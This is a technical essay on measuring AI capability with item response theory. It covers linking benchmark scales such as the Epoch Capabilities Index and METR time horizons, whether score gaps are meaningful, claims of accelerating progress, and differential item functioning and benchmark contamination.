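Some conclusions about progress do not depend on the anchors. Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Different anchors would change both figures but not their ratio of 2.3, which can be calculated within a single release without linking its scale to another release's.

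Converting the index to another quantity can also remove the arbitrary unit. In the paper, a system's time horizon was approximately exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is its capability on the WinoGrande scale. The most capable systems improved by 0.55 units a year, which implies that their horizons doubled about every four months. Switching to the ECI scale multiplies the yearly gain by 23.8 and divides the coefficient of C by 23.8, so the doubling time stays the same.

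However, the index now includes METR's time horizons among its 59 benchmarks. The paper's 38 benchmarks did not include them, so a close match between time horizons and the current index is weaker evidence than the match in the paper.

### One fixed benchmark and ten anchors

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a capability scale to estimate how fast the price of AI services has fallen at constant quality. The scale uses 4,605 scores from 782 systems on 64 benchmarks, again about five scores per free parameter. Zhu gives GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 0, so capability is measured in log-odds on that benchmark.

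The calibration first fits ten anchor benchmarks by themselves, then holds their parameters fixed while estimating everything else. To qualify as an anchor, a benchmark needed at least ten scores from each side of July 1, 2024, so the anchors connect old systems with new ones. Its scores for later systems also had to have a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points.

Fixing the anchors prevents a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the connection between generations, but any defect in an anchor then affects the whole scale. Zhu found that six anchors seemed to favour systems from particular release years, possibly because some systems had seen the questions in training.

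Zhu then rebuilt the scale without these six anchors. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the estimated price decline, calculated from the point estimates of capability, changed from 59% a year with all ten anchors to 32% without the six.

An arbitrary origin or unit cannot explain this difference. Zhu's regression has the form

log price = α + β × capability + month effect

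and the month effects measure the change in price. If we double every capability, β halves. If we add a constant, α absorbs it. The month effects stay the same in both cases, so removing the six anchors must have changed the relative spacing of the systems or the amount of error in their estimated capabilities.

Measurement error alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the annual decline in log price still fell from 0.75 to 0.35 after correcting for it. Zhu's pre-specified method showed a smaller change, from 0.51 to 0.34, with an interval that included no change. The ranking is therefore much better supported than any particular rate of price decline.

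### Linking sets of items through shared systems

Researchers may link separate fits because results are missing or because a single fit would take too much computation. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* introduces ATLAS, a test that chooses questions for each language model according to its earlier answers. Preparing the test required fitting the 3PL to thousands of items, which were too many for a single fit.

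They divided the items into sets of at least 100 and calibrated each set separately. The data included more than 3,000 language models, so each fit had many more agents than items, as in most human tests. By the paper's estimate, computing time grows with the cube of the number of items. Dividing 5,600 items into 56 sets of 100 would therefore reduce it by a factor of about 3,100.

Every model in the calibration had answered every item, so all could serve as anchors. The mean/sigma method linked the sets by matching averages and spreads. With so many shared models, random error in the link should be very small.

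A systematic error can remain if some sets measure ability less precisely than others. Suppose the true abilities have a standard deviation of 1, and two sets give estimates with independent errors whose standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5. The estimates then have standard deviations of 1.04 and 1.12. Matching these spreads would stretch one scale by 7% relative to the other, and adding more models would not correct this distortion. Using sets of similar size and quality reduces the problem.

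In ATLAS, once the item parameters are fixed, a new model needs to answer only 30 to 89 items on average, depending on the benchmark. Two models can answer different HellaSwag items, for example, and still receive comparable abilities. ATLAS reports a separate ability for each benchmark, so this link does not put HellaSwag abilities on the same scale as GSM8K (school mathematics) abilities.

### Restandardizing after every step

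*Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) ranks AI systems using 5,371 scores that developers reported for 354 system configurations on 148 benchmarks. These are about 10% of the possible scores. The response curve is the cumulative normal distribution instead of the logistic function, but the scale's origin and unit are still free.

The fit alternates between estimating the benchmarks' curves and updating the systems' abilities. After each update, Lin and Lin standardize the abilities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and adjust the benchmarks' parameters to match, using the formulas that give equivalent values in the 2PL. The predicted scores don't change, so this step only keeps the scale from drifting during the fit.

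The resulting unit depends on which systems are in the fit. Suppose three systems have abilities 0, 1 and 2, which become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after standardization. If a fourth system with ability 5 joins them, the four standardized abilities are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. The system with ability 2 drops from 1.22 to 0 even though its ability hasn't changed. Fixed anchor systems would have prevented this, provided their own estimates stayed the same.

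Lin and Lin stop after six rounds. When they continued to 48, the abilities agreed less well with rankings on benchmarks they had left out of the fit. Stopping early may improve predictions, but the abilities can then depend on the starting values and the number of rounds as well as on the data.

Lin and Lin's method also differs from the ECI in how it handles duplicated evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Lin and Lin give less weight to benchmarks whose descriptions resemble those of many others. When they added copies of existing benchmarks with identical scores, systems moved an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. Duplicates matter most when benchmarks favour different systems, and such disagreement is a sign that one ability may not be enough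 to explain the scores.

### Linking two versions of METR's time horizon

METR expresses time horizons in hours and minutes of human work. It estimates each horizon from a particular set of tasks, so a new set can give a different scale, even though the unit doesn't seem arbitrary.

Costa's audit of the public evidence on AI progress up to August 12, 2026, compared Time Horizon 1.0 with its successor, 1.1, using the seven systems that had horizons on both. On a logarithmic scale, the line from old values to new ones had a slope of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Multiplying every horizon by the same factor would have given a slope of 1.

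With a slope of 1.206, a 16-fold difference between two systems' horizons on the old version becomes about a 28-fold difference on the new one. Progress that doubles horizons every seven months on the old version doubles them every 5.8 months on the new one. An analyst who used old values for early systems and new values for later ones could mistake this change of scale for faster progress.

The evidence for a stretch is fairly consistent but comes from few systems. The slope stayed between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system was left out. Costa's regression ignores errors in the old horizons. Such errors usually make a slope too shallow, so the true stretch could be larger.

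Costa then calculated that the seven available systems give an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take 31 systems for the time horizons and 23 for the link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, assuming the same noise and spread of scores.

The earlier finding that MMLU-Pro looks like a uniformly harder MMLU in log-odds is therefore weak. With six systems, the 95% interval for the slope runs from about 0.79 to 1.16, where a slope of 1 would mean uniformly harder.

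Choosing systems with more widely spread scores could reduce these numbers, because the standard error of a slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the old scores. By the same power calculation, doubling the spread of the systems' log horizons would cut the number of systems needed to detect a 10% departure from 31 to about ten. Costa recommends planning such a panel in advance and including systems from several developers.

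A mistake in this link could affect much of the public record. Of the audit's 71 quantitative results, excluding release records, 52 came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. Costa calculates that the evidence is about as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 equally represented sources. The 52 results share tasks and methods, so they are not 52 independent confirmations of a trend.

Since the audit, METR has published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates public models and reports that their capabilities are getting harder to measure. If its tasks differ from those in Time Horizon 1.1, adding the new results to the older series will require another link, with its own slope and error.

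### Which claims the links support

Each design supports some comparisons better than others. The table applies only if sampling error is small enough for the comparison and a single ability describes the systems adequately.

| Scale | A claim its link supports | A claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | In one release, A leads B by half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | A is eight points better than B, when their scores come from different releases |
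| Zhu's price scale | A ranks above B with or without the six doubtful anchors | Prices at constant quality fell by 59% a year |
| ATLAS | A has a higher HellaSwag ability than B, although they answered different items | A is more able on HellaSwag than on GSM8K |
| Balance of Benchmarks | A ranks above B in the same fit | A became less capable because its standardized ability fell after new systems joined |
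| METR time horizons | On version 1.1, A's horizon is twice B's | Progress accelerated, when the series mixes versions 1.0 and 1.1 |

Claims in the last column usually lack a specific piece of evidence. Scores from a common release would settle the ECI comparison, and running the same systems on both METR versions would help separate real acceleration from a change in the scale. The price claim is harder to support because it depends on the distances between systems, which depend on both the anchors and the shape of the response curve.

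## Do gaps between scores mean anything beyond their order?

Under the logistic link, three AI systems that score 27%, 50% and 88% on a benchmark of slope 1 have abilities of −1, 0 and 2 relative to its difficulty, so the second gap is twice the first. A different link would keep the systems in the same order but could change the relative size of the gaps. How much an analyst can learn about the gaps from the data depends on what they assume about the link.

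| Assumption about the link | What exact pass rates determine |
|---|---|
| Known | Gaps between abilities, up to a unit |
| Unknown but the same for every item, with success depending only on ability minus difficulty | Gaps up to a unit, if abilities and difficulties vary richly enough |
| Unknown and possibly different for each item | Only the order of the agents |

### Two links that fit the same scores

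*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried a second link, under which a benchmark score rises in a straight line with capability until it reaches 100%. In cross-validation, the straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%. Two standard model-selection criteria slightly favoured the logistic curve. Both links therefore fit the data, more than 1,300 scores, almost equally well.

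The choice can still decide which of two gaps is larger. In this constructed example, both links reproduce all six scores, apart from rounding:

| | A | B | C | B's lead over A | C's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on benchmark 1 | 50% | 70% | 85% | | |
| Score on benchmark 2 | 20.9% | 60.9% | 90.9% | | |
| Ability, logistic link | 0 | 0.85 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Ability, straight-line link | 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

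In each fit, benchmark 2 is about twice as steep as benchmark 1. C's lead over B is the larger gap under the logistic link but the smaller one under the straight line.

A third benchmark could show whether the logistic fit or the straight line is right, provided all three benchmarks share the same link. If A scores 5% on it and C scores 95%, the logistic fit predicts 48% for B and the straight line predicts 56%.

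### Recovering gaps without knowing the link

In 1964, Luce and Tukey published a theory of additive conjoint measurement, which shows how to obtain gaps from order alone when two factors combine by addition. In a test, the factors are the agent's ability and the item's easiness. Suppose that success depends only on ability minus difficulty, through some increasing curve that nobody knows, and that three agents have these pass rates:

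| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier item | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Harder item | 27% | 50% | 73% |

B does as well on the harder item as A does on the easier one, so B's lead over A in ability exactly offsets the extra difficulty. C does as well on the harder item as B does on the easier one, so C's lead over B offsets the same extra difficulty. The two leads are therefore equal, whatever the shape of the curve.

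With a continuous range of abilities and difficulties, this reasoning fixes the whole scale. Suppose that a second solution, with its own link, fits every pass rate, and let f and g convert the old abilities and difficulties into the new ones. Raising an agent's ability and an item's difficulty by the same amount d leaves the pass rate unchanged, so the new values must also rise together:

f(θ + d) − f(θ) = g(b + d) − g(b)

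The left side does not involve b and the right side does not involve θ, so both depend only on d. Steps that are equal on the old scale therefore stay equal to each other on the new one. An increasing function with this property is a straight line, so the two solutions can differ only by a shift and a stretch.

A real test has finitely many agents and items, and exact ties are rare, but inequalities still help us compare gaps. If C passed the harder item only 70% of the time, C's lead over B would be smaller than B's lead over A, though we could not tell by how much. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* studies when a finite set of such comparisons fixes the scale up to a shift and a stretch.

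### The case for Rasch intervals

The Rasch model has the additive form that the theory requires. Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979), in *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, argued that it lets researchers apply conjoint measurement to imperfect data. They analysed two datasets with a Rasch program and with a program that assumes no particular link. The second program searches for the increasing transformation that makes the table of pass rates most nearly additive.

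One dataset contained nine facts about each of 490 released convicts, such as whether they had a history of drug use. The other, which Rasch had published, came from an intelligence test taken by 1,094 Danish military recruits.

| | Convicts | Recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two programs' abilities | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Remaining departure from additivity ("stress") | 27.1% | 9.5% |
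| Failures of double cancellation | 24% | 11% |
| Slope relating the two programs' abilities | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Slope relating their item values | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Any additive table must satisfy double cancellation. If A does better on item 2 than B does on item 1, and B does better on item 3 than C does on item 2, then A must do better on item 3 than C does on item 1, because adding the first two inequalities gives the third. Perline and colleagues checked every set of three rows and three columns, and the table above gives the failure rate for the stricter of their two versions of the test.

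The recruits' results support the Rasch intervals fairly well. The program could fit any increasing curve, and the one it produced was close to the logistic. The two slopes also nearly match, as they should if abilities and item values share a unit. But the failure rate of 11% is well above the 0.2% to 2.6% that an earlier study found for judgements of loudness.

The correlations are much weaker evidence, because they were just as high for the convicts, whose data fitted badly. Each row of the tables also pooled people with the same total score, which Perline and colleagues say only the Rasch model justifies. With AI systems, evaluators can use repeated runs instead of pooling, so they could test double cancellation on directly measured pass rates.

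Supporters of the Rasch model sometimes claim more than such tests can show. *Observations are Always Ordinal; Measurements, however, Must be Interval* calls the model the "necessary and sufficient means" of turning counts into linear measures. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) makes the weaker claim that fitting a Rasch model could in principle produce a conjoint measurement but does not do so automatically.

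The argument also does not apply directly to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each benchmark its own slope. Response curves with different slopes cross, which violates the additive rule.

### Intervals that come from error

A link function can be read as an assumption about random error. Suppose an agent passes an item whenever its ability plus a random error exceeds the item's difficulty. Logistic errors give the Rasch model, normal errors give a slightly different curve, and uniform errors give a straight line.

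In reply to a 2004 defence of item response theory, the psychologist Joel Michell objected that claims to measure psychological attributes with these models depend entirely on the assumed form of the errors. He also accused psychometricians of never testing whether the attributes are quantities. The recruits' data partly counter the first objection, because the link-free program recovered nearly the same scale from them.

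A related puzzle, the Rasch paradox, is that a more exact test seems to give less information about the gaps between abilities. If the disturbances shrink towards zero, an agent passes every item below its ability and fails every item above it. Agents with abilities 1, 2 and 2.9 then have identical records on items of difficulty 0 and 3. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, argues that the paradox is genuine. Sijtsma and Emons, in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, reply that it disappears once one separates the formal model from the data and from ideas about how people answer. Either way, evaluators face the problem in practice, because an AI system that always gives the same answer to each question produces this kind of record.

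### Equal steps or equal ratios

Even a perfect Rasch fit leaves a choice open. Writing t for exp(θ) and B for exp(b), as in the analysis of guessing, gives two forms of one model:

P = σ(θ − b) = t/(t + B)

Three agents with θ = 0, 1 and 2 have t = 1, 2.7 and 7.4. The gaps between them are equal on the θ scale, but on the t scale the second gap is 2.7 times the first. Both forms of the model give the same probability to every answer, so no data can distinguish between them.

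Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, presents this as a paradox about the type of scale. In the θ form, the only permitted change is a shift, so the unit looks absolute and the zero arbitrary. In another form, the reverse is true. Van der Linden resolves the paradox by allowing every transformation that preserves the fit. One can then stretch or squeeze the ability axis in any way that leaves each agent's success probabilities unchanged, so the scale is only ordinal.

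That conclusion is right about the word "ability", but the data do establish the odds ratios between agents. In both forms, the middle agent's odds of success on every item are 2.7 times the weakest agent's, and the strongest agent's odds are 2.7 times the middle agent's. Calling these two improvements equal is a convention.

The same choice arises with time horizons. The conversion from capability C in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, exp(3.69C − 4.58), gives these values:

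| Capability C | Time horizon | Gain in capability | Gain in horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 3.8 minutes | | |
| 2.1 | 24 minutes | 0.5 | 20 minutes |
| 2.6 | 150 minutes | 0.5 | 127 minutes |

If a system's C rises by a steady 0.5 units a year, its horizon grows exponentially. In the paper, C and the logarithm of the horizon lie close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.85. This supports the conversion but gives no reason to prefer C to the horizon as the measure of ability.

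### A different curve for every item

Without a shared link, the order of the agents is meaningful but the gaps between their scores are not. For any increasing function f, we can replace every ability θ with f(θ) and redraw each item's curve so that it gives the same pass rate at the new position. This can change the gaps, but it preserves every probability and the order of the agents.

Some psychometric methods work within this limit. Mokken scaling assumes a single ability, local independence and curves that never fall as ability rises, but nothing else about the curves' shape. A stricter version also requires that the curves not cross, so that the items have the same order of difficulty for every agent. *Exploring Alternate Latent Trait Metrics with the Filtered Monotonic Polynomial IRT Model* (2016) explains that if there is a single ability, local independence holds and the curves strictly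 rise, the agents have a unique order, but any increasing transformation of their abilities is equally good.

If each benchmark can have its own curve relating capability to performance, the capability scores don't determine which of two jumps between OpenAI's GPT models was larger. In a fit that included older data, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61. The second jump was about 1.6 times the first, although many users had been less impressed by it. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change less noticeable, and warns that the early estimates rest on sparse data. But replacing each score C with 1 − exp(−C) preserves the order and makes the jumps 0.17 and 0.12, so the first is larger.

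An analyst can restore definite gaps by fixing the distribution of ability instead of the link. Cui and Xu describe results by Douglas and He, who showed that if ability is uniformly distributed, the individual curves become identified as the test grows longer. An agent's ability is then its percentile in the population. For AI systems, this makes the gaps depend on what developers release. If a company reached the same final ability through a hundred small upgrades instead of one large one, its releases would take up far more of the scale.

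### Does AI capability have a good y-axis?

Critics of capability graphs argue that no existing measure has a scale on which equal distances mean equal improvements. Percentage scores are bounded at 0 and 100, and the intervals of the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on its link function. Time horizons are measured in human working time, which has a real unit and a real zero, but ability may not be proportional to that time.

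The choice of link makes little difference to the overall pattern. Scores on the index correlate at about 0.97 with their own ranks, so a graph of the ranks looks much like a graph of the scores. But a correlation of 0.97 is too low to show whether progress is speeding up. If ability rises evenly from 0 to 1, its square starts flat and ends up climbing twice as fast as ability itself, yet the two correlate at 0.968.

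Benchmark designers aim new tests at the range where current systems differ. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, systems could keep saturating benchmarks at the same pace. Benchmark slopes are meant to correct for this, but the correction relies on all benchmarks having response curves that differ only by a shift and a stretch.

For example, suppose only two systems took both an old benchmark and its successor. They scored 95% and 98% on the old one, and 2% and 5% on the new one. The table compares the logistic link with two asymmetric links. All three fit these scores exactly.

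| Link | Slope of the new benchmark relative to the old | Ability range of the new benchmark relative to the old |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − exp(−exp(x)) | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| exp(−exp(−x)) | 0.29 | 3.5 |

The range here is the increase in ability needed to raise a score from 2% to 98%. If the best systems take two years to cross each benchmark's range, progress is steady under the first link, slows to less than a third of its former speed under the second, and becomes 3.5 times as fast under the third. Systems with middling scores on both benchmarks would help identify the link, if both benchmarks have the same one.

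How large an advance in ability a longer time horizon represents depends on whether ability is taken to be proportional to the horizon or to its logarithm. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would be a larger advance than all earlier progress from zero. On the logarithmic scale, the increase is a factor of 2.5, or about 0.24 units of C by the paper's conversion. That is roughly five months of progress at the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year. The logarithmic scale seems more natural for ability because the time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty. Exponential growth in horizons would then reflect steady growth in the difficulty that systems can handle.

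The horizon is still meaningful. "The new system can do tasks that take people two and a half times as long" is a claim about tasks and minutes, and doesn't depend on a theory of ability. The critics similarly recommend concrete indicators, such as security incidents or what customers will pay, over a general scale. The conjoint argument also allows a middle position, in which we can sometimes use data to rank the gaps without measuring them.

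### Is progress accelerating?

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for a change in how fast the leading systems were improving and found one in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95. Shifting the whole scale or stretching it evenly leaves this ratio the same, but other transformations that preserve the order of scores can change it, because the systems before and after the break occupy different parts of the scale.

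The speeds immediately on either side of a sudden break are more robust. If f is a smooth transformation, the speed on the new scale is

f′(C) × (speed on the old scale)

If speed suddenly doubles, it doubles on every smoothly related scale, whether that is C, the horizon or its logarithm. This is because capability is the same just before and just after the break, so f′(C) cancels in the ratio of the two speeds. Gradual acceleration, however, can appear or disappear when the scale changes.

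The 2024 estimate compares average speeds over long periods, so it doesn't establish that the change was sudden. The paper's method counted a ratio above 2 as an acceleration, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none. The ratio in the real data was just below 2.

METR's time horizons also suggest faster progress from 2024, but the two findings may share a flaw. Benchmarks released since then have discriminations about 1.5 times as high, on average, as older ones. METR's tasks similarly combine very short software actions with longer projects, which may separate systems more sharply. Fitting one curve to both kinds of task could produce a bend in the trend even if ability rose steadily, because the scale would not be smooth where they meet. Changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%,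 which is some evidence of misfit. The change makes the fitted curve steeper, so it falls to a 50% success rate at a shorter task length.

Steeper new benchmarks do not by themselves show that the acceleration is an illusion. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, found that harder items had higher discriminations in all six available datasets, and showed that a suitable transformation of the ability scale removes the pattern. For AI benchmarks, such a transformation would stretch the upper part of the scale. If it made the new benchmarks as steep as the old ones, recent gains would grow by about half and the acceleration would look stronger.

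An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring gaps in time. If an open-weight system matches a closed system's ability eight months after the closed system's release, the lag is eight months under any increasing transformation of the ability scale. If the next lag is four months, open-weight developers are catching up sooner. That conclusion depends only on the order of the systems' abilities and their release dates.

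## What if some items favour one group of agents?

Linking two tests through shared items assumes that each shared item is equally hard for everyone. An item violates this assumption, and is said to have differential item functioning (DIF), if agents of the same ability but from different groups have different chances of passing it. The groups may be model families, release periods, humans and AI systems, or test languages, as when the same systems answer a question in English and in Swahili. An item without DIF is invariant, and a test has measurement invariance if all its items are invariant.

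Two groups can have different pass rates on an item that has no DIF. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, separate DIF from "impact", a real difference in ability between groups. If newer models pass an item more often only because they are more able, the item is invariant. To check this, an evaluator has to compare agents of equal ability, but the ability estimates come from items that may themselves have DIF.

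### Two groups and four items

Suppose all agents in group A have the same ability level, all agents in group B share a different one, and both groups take the same four items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pass rate | 73% | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| B's pass rate | 62% | 38% | 18% | 62% |
| B's log-odds minus A's | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The groups are nearly tied on average accuracy, at 44% for A and 45% for B. The Rasch model without DIF does not fit, because it requires the same log-odds gap on every item. To allow for DIF, give group B an advantage δⱼ on item j:

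Group A: ηᵢⱼ = θᵢ − bⱼ

Group B: ηᵢⱼ = θᵢ − bⱼ + δⱼ

Now add a constant k to every ability in group B and subtract k from every δⱼ. The log-odds stay the same, because

(θᵢ + k) − bⱼ + (δⱼ − k) = θᵢ − bⱼ + δⱼ

No number of agents or repeated runs can determine k, so an equal advantage on every item cannot be distinguished from higher ability. The table gives three of the infinitely many solutions for the example.

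| Assumption | B's ability minus A's | B's advantage on items 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1 is invariant | −0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| Item 4 is invariant | 1.5 | −2, −2, −2, 0 |
| The advantages average zero | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |

All three rows give the same pass rates, although B is weaker than A in the first row, stronger in the second and equal in the third. Letting every item have its own difficulty in each group has the same effect as giving the groups separate tests. The graph of agents and items splits into two blocks, even though everyone answered the same questions.

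The data do determine how the advantages differ between items. B's advantage on item 4 exceeds its advantage on item 1 by 2 in every row. *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning* (Bechger and Maris, 2014) therefore defines DIF for pairs of items instead of single items. A nonzero difference shows that at least one item of the pair has DIF, but not which one. A difference of zero does not rule out DIF in either item. B's advantage is the same on items 1 and 2 in every row, but in the second row both items have DIF of −2.

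In the 2PL, a shift of k in ability changes the log-odds on item j by aⱼk. A group's advantage is therefore indistinguishable from higher ability if it is proportional to discrimination across the items. If the discriminations can also differ between groups, the unit of B's scale is undetermined as well as its origin. Psychometricians call a difference in discrimination non-uniform DIF, because the advantage on the item then varies with ability. One item with the same difficulty and the same nonzero discrimination in both groups would fix both the origin and the unit.

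### Leaked answers

Benchmark contamination is a form of DIF in which one group of agents has seen the answers to some items. In the example, B's developers may have trained on item 4, which would explain B's advantage of 2 there. But the results fit equally well if A's developers trained on items 1, 2 and 3. If B had seen the answers to all four items and gained equally on each, no item would show DIF, and B would appear more able.

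Real leaks may help more on some items than on others. Suppose an agent answers memorized items correctly 99% of the time. Memorization then raises its log-odds of success by 3.6 on an item it would otherwise pass 73% of the time, and by 5.6 on an item it would otherwise pass 27% of the time. If the whole benchmark leaked, the harder item would favour the contaminated group by 2 more than the easier one. The evaluator could detect that difference, but would still count the 3.6 common to both items as ability. Real progress on hard problems could also produce the same difference.

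Evaluators often do not know which agents have seen the answers. Wallin and Huang describe models that infer the groups from the responses, including one that sorts both test takers and items into hidden classes to detect leaks. Hidden groups alone are not evidence of DIF, because if all the items are invariant, two hidden groups with different abilities produce the same responses as one population with two clusters of ability.

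### Choosing which items to trust

The usual solution is to choose some anchor items in advance and assume that they are invariant. With a single anchor, the model fits the example perfectly whether the choice is right or wrong. If items 1 and 4 are both anchors, they imply ability gaps of −0.5 and 1.5, so they cannot both be invariant, and the evaluator would see the misfit. Anchors that all favour the same group by the same amount would cause no misfit. A longer list makes the estimated gap more precise but is more likely to include an item that is not invariant.

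Some methods, such as the Mantel–Haenszel test, have no explicit anchors. This test sorts agents into bands of similar total score, compares the two groups' odds of passing an item within each band, and combines the comparisons. The total score serves as the anchor, so DIF in the items that make it up can distort the comparison. "Purification" is meant to correct this by removing the items that show DIF, recomputing the scores and testing again until the selection stops changing. Wallin and Huang point out that a stable selection is not necessarily invariant.

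Another approach assumes that most items are free of DIF without specifying which ones. The evaluator chooses the ability gap that minimizes the sum of the absolute advantages. In the Rasch model, that gap is the median of the log-odds gaps. In the example the median is −0.5, which gives the first row of the table. The absolute advantages in that row add up to 2, compared with 6 in the second row and 3 in the third. In the 2PL, steeper items get more weight in the median.

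Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) use this rule in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* to obtain confidence intervals and tests for each item. Their method requires a large enough share of items to be free of DIF. They explain that purification lacks valid p-values because it tests the items with the same data that it used to select the anchors. In *Anchor Point Selection*, Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) choose the gap with the Gini index, a measure of inequality from economics. The index favours solutions where a few items account for most of the DIF.

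Penalized estimation involves a similar choice, which depends on the form of the penalty. Penalizing the absolute advantages (the "lasso") favours the median gap, while penalizing their squares, or using a normal prior centred on zero, favours the mean. The mean gap in the example is 0, so B comes out weaker than A with the first penalty and equal to A with the second, and we cannot tell from the responses which is correct.

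The majority assumption is risky for old public benchmarks. Suppose that 80 of 100 answers leaked to the newer models and raised their log-odds of answering those items correctly by 1. The median rule would add 1 to the newer models' estimated ability and flag the 20 clean items as biased against them. An evaluator who then deleted the flagged items would keep only the leaked ones. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance*, warn that a penalized fit may still return a solution with few DIF items when DIF is widespread.

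Outside evidence about particular items is more useful than another statistical rule. A problem written after a system's release cannot have been in its training data. A bilingual reader can check whether a translation has changed a question. Even a few items known to favour neither group can correct an error shared by all the others, although the estimate will be less precise with fewer such items.

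An evaluator who finds an item with DIF can delete it or give it a separate difficulty in each group. Deleting the item removes it from everyone's score and may leave a topic uncovered. Separate difficulties keep the item useful for comparing agents within a group, but it then provides no information about the gap between groups.

### Do newer models have an extra advantage on hard problems?

*CurveShift* groups models by release period and tests whether those released since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, do better on hard tasks than their overall ability predicts. METR's data seemed to suggest this at first, because success on tasks that take people 15 to 60 minutes rose by 6 percentage points a year before that date and by 37 points a year afterwards.

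But a Rasch model without any DIF predicted a rise of 38.8 points a year for the same tasks. As ability grows, tasks move from the flat bottom of the logistic curve to its steep middle, so their pass rates climb faster. Only tasks longer than four hours improved clearly faster than predicted, by 21 points a year instead of 12.9. Newer models had also run with newer supporting software, so the effects of model and software were confounded in the METR data.

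The paper therefore used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems that models answer without such software. The data were results from 66 models on 1,055 problems, 350 of them labelled "hard". A 2PL with an extra advantage δ for newer models had the ridge described earlier. For example, suppose that the newer models are 2 units more able on average. Their lead on hard problems is then 2α + δ, where α is the discrimination of those problems. A lead of 2.4 fits both α = 1 with δ = 0.4 and α = 1.2 with δ = 0.

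Instead of estimating both, the paper measured ability on the easy and medium problems alone and then calculated δ for several fixed values of α:

| Discrimination of hard problems (α) | Advantage of newer models (δ) |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.35 |
| 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 1.00 | 0.40 |
| about 1.22 | 0 |

The paper's main result is an advantage of 0.40, which would raise a pass rate of 18% to about 25%. The paper calls this a conservative choice because its estimate of the discrimination, α, was 0.83. However, the same kind of fit also gave an estimate of 0.83 in a simulation where the true discrimination was 1, so 0.40 may be closer to a best estimate than to a cautious one.

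The result also depends on the anchors. Before a small correction for bias, δ was 0.45 with both easy and medium problems as anchors, 0.72 with easy problems alone and 0.32 with medium problems alone. This suggests that medium problems also favoured newer models compared with easy problems, so the two sets are probably not both invariant.

Contamination does not seem to explain the advantage. The paper's uncorrected estimate rose from 0.45 to 0.67 when only results on problems that appeared after a model's release were included. This filter left about 15% of the results and gave different models different problems, so the increase itself means little.

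The choice of models is a bigger concern. Without OpenAI's models, the uncorrected estimate fell to 0.15. Resampling whole model families gave an interval from −0.25 to 0.73. The evidence for an extra gain on hard problems is fairly good for these 66 models but weak for models from a new developer.

### Can DIF reverse close rankings?

A small amount of DIF can decide which of two nearly equal agents ranks higher, though it may hardly matter when the agents are far apart. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested this with five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) on five benchmarks, each with complete results from 1,823 to 5,000 models.

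They first predicted the responses from several abilities, without using the family labels, and then measured how far each family departed from the prediction on each item. Among items of similar topic and difficulty, they kept the half with the smallest differences between families, and they weighted these items to preserve the benchmark's original mix. They selected the items using models from half of the publishers and computed new scores for models from the other half, then swapped the two halves and repeated the process.

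A shorter test can reverse close rankings by chance, so Zheng and Yang also drew 1,000 random selections of the same size and mix. The table covers pairs of models that came from different families and publishers and originally scored within one percentage point of each other.

| Benchmark | Close pairs | Reversed on low-DIF items | Reversed on random items (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
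| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

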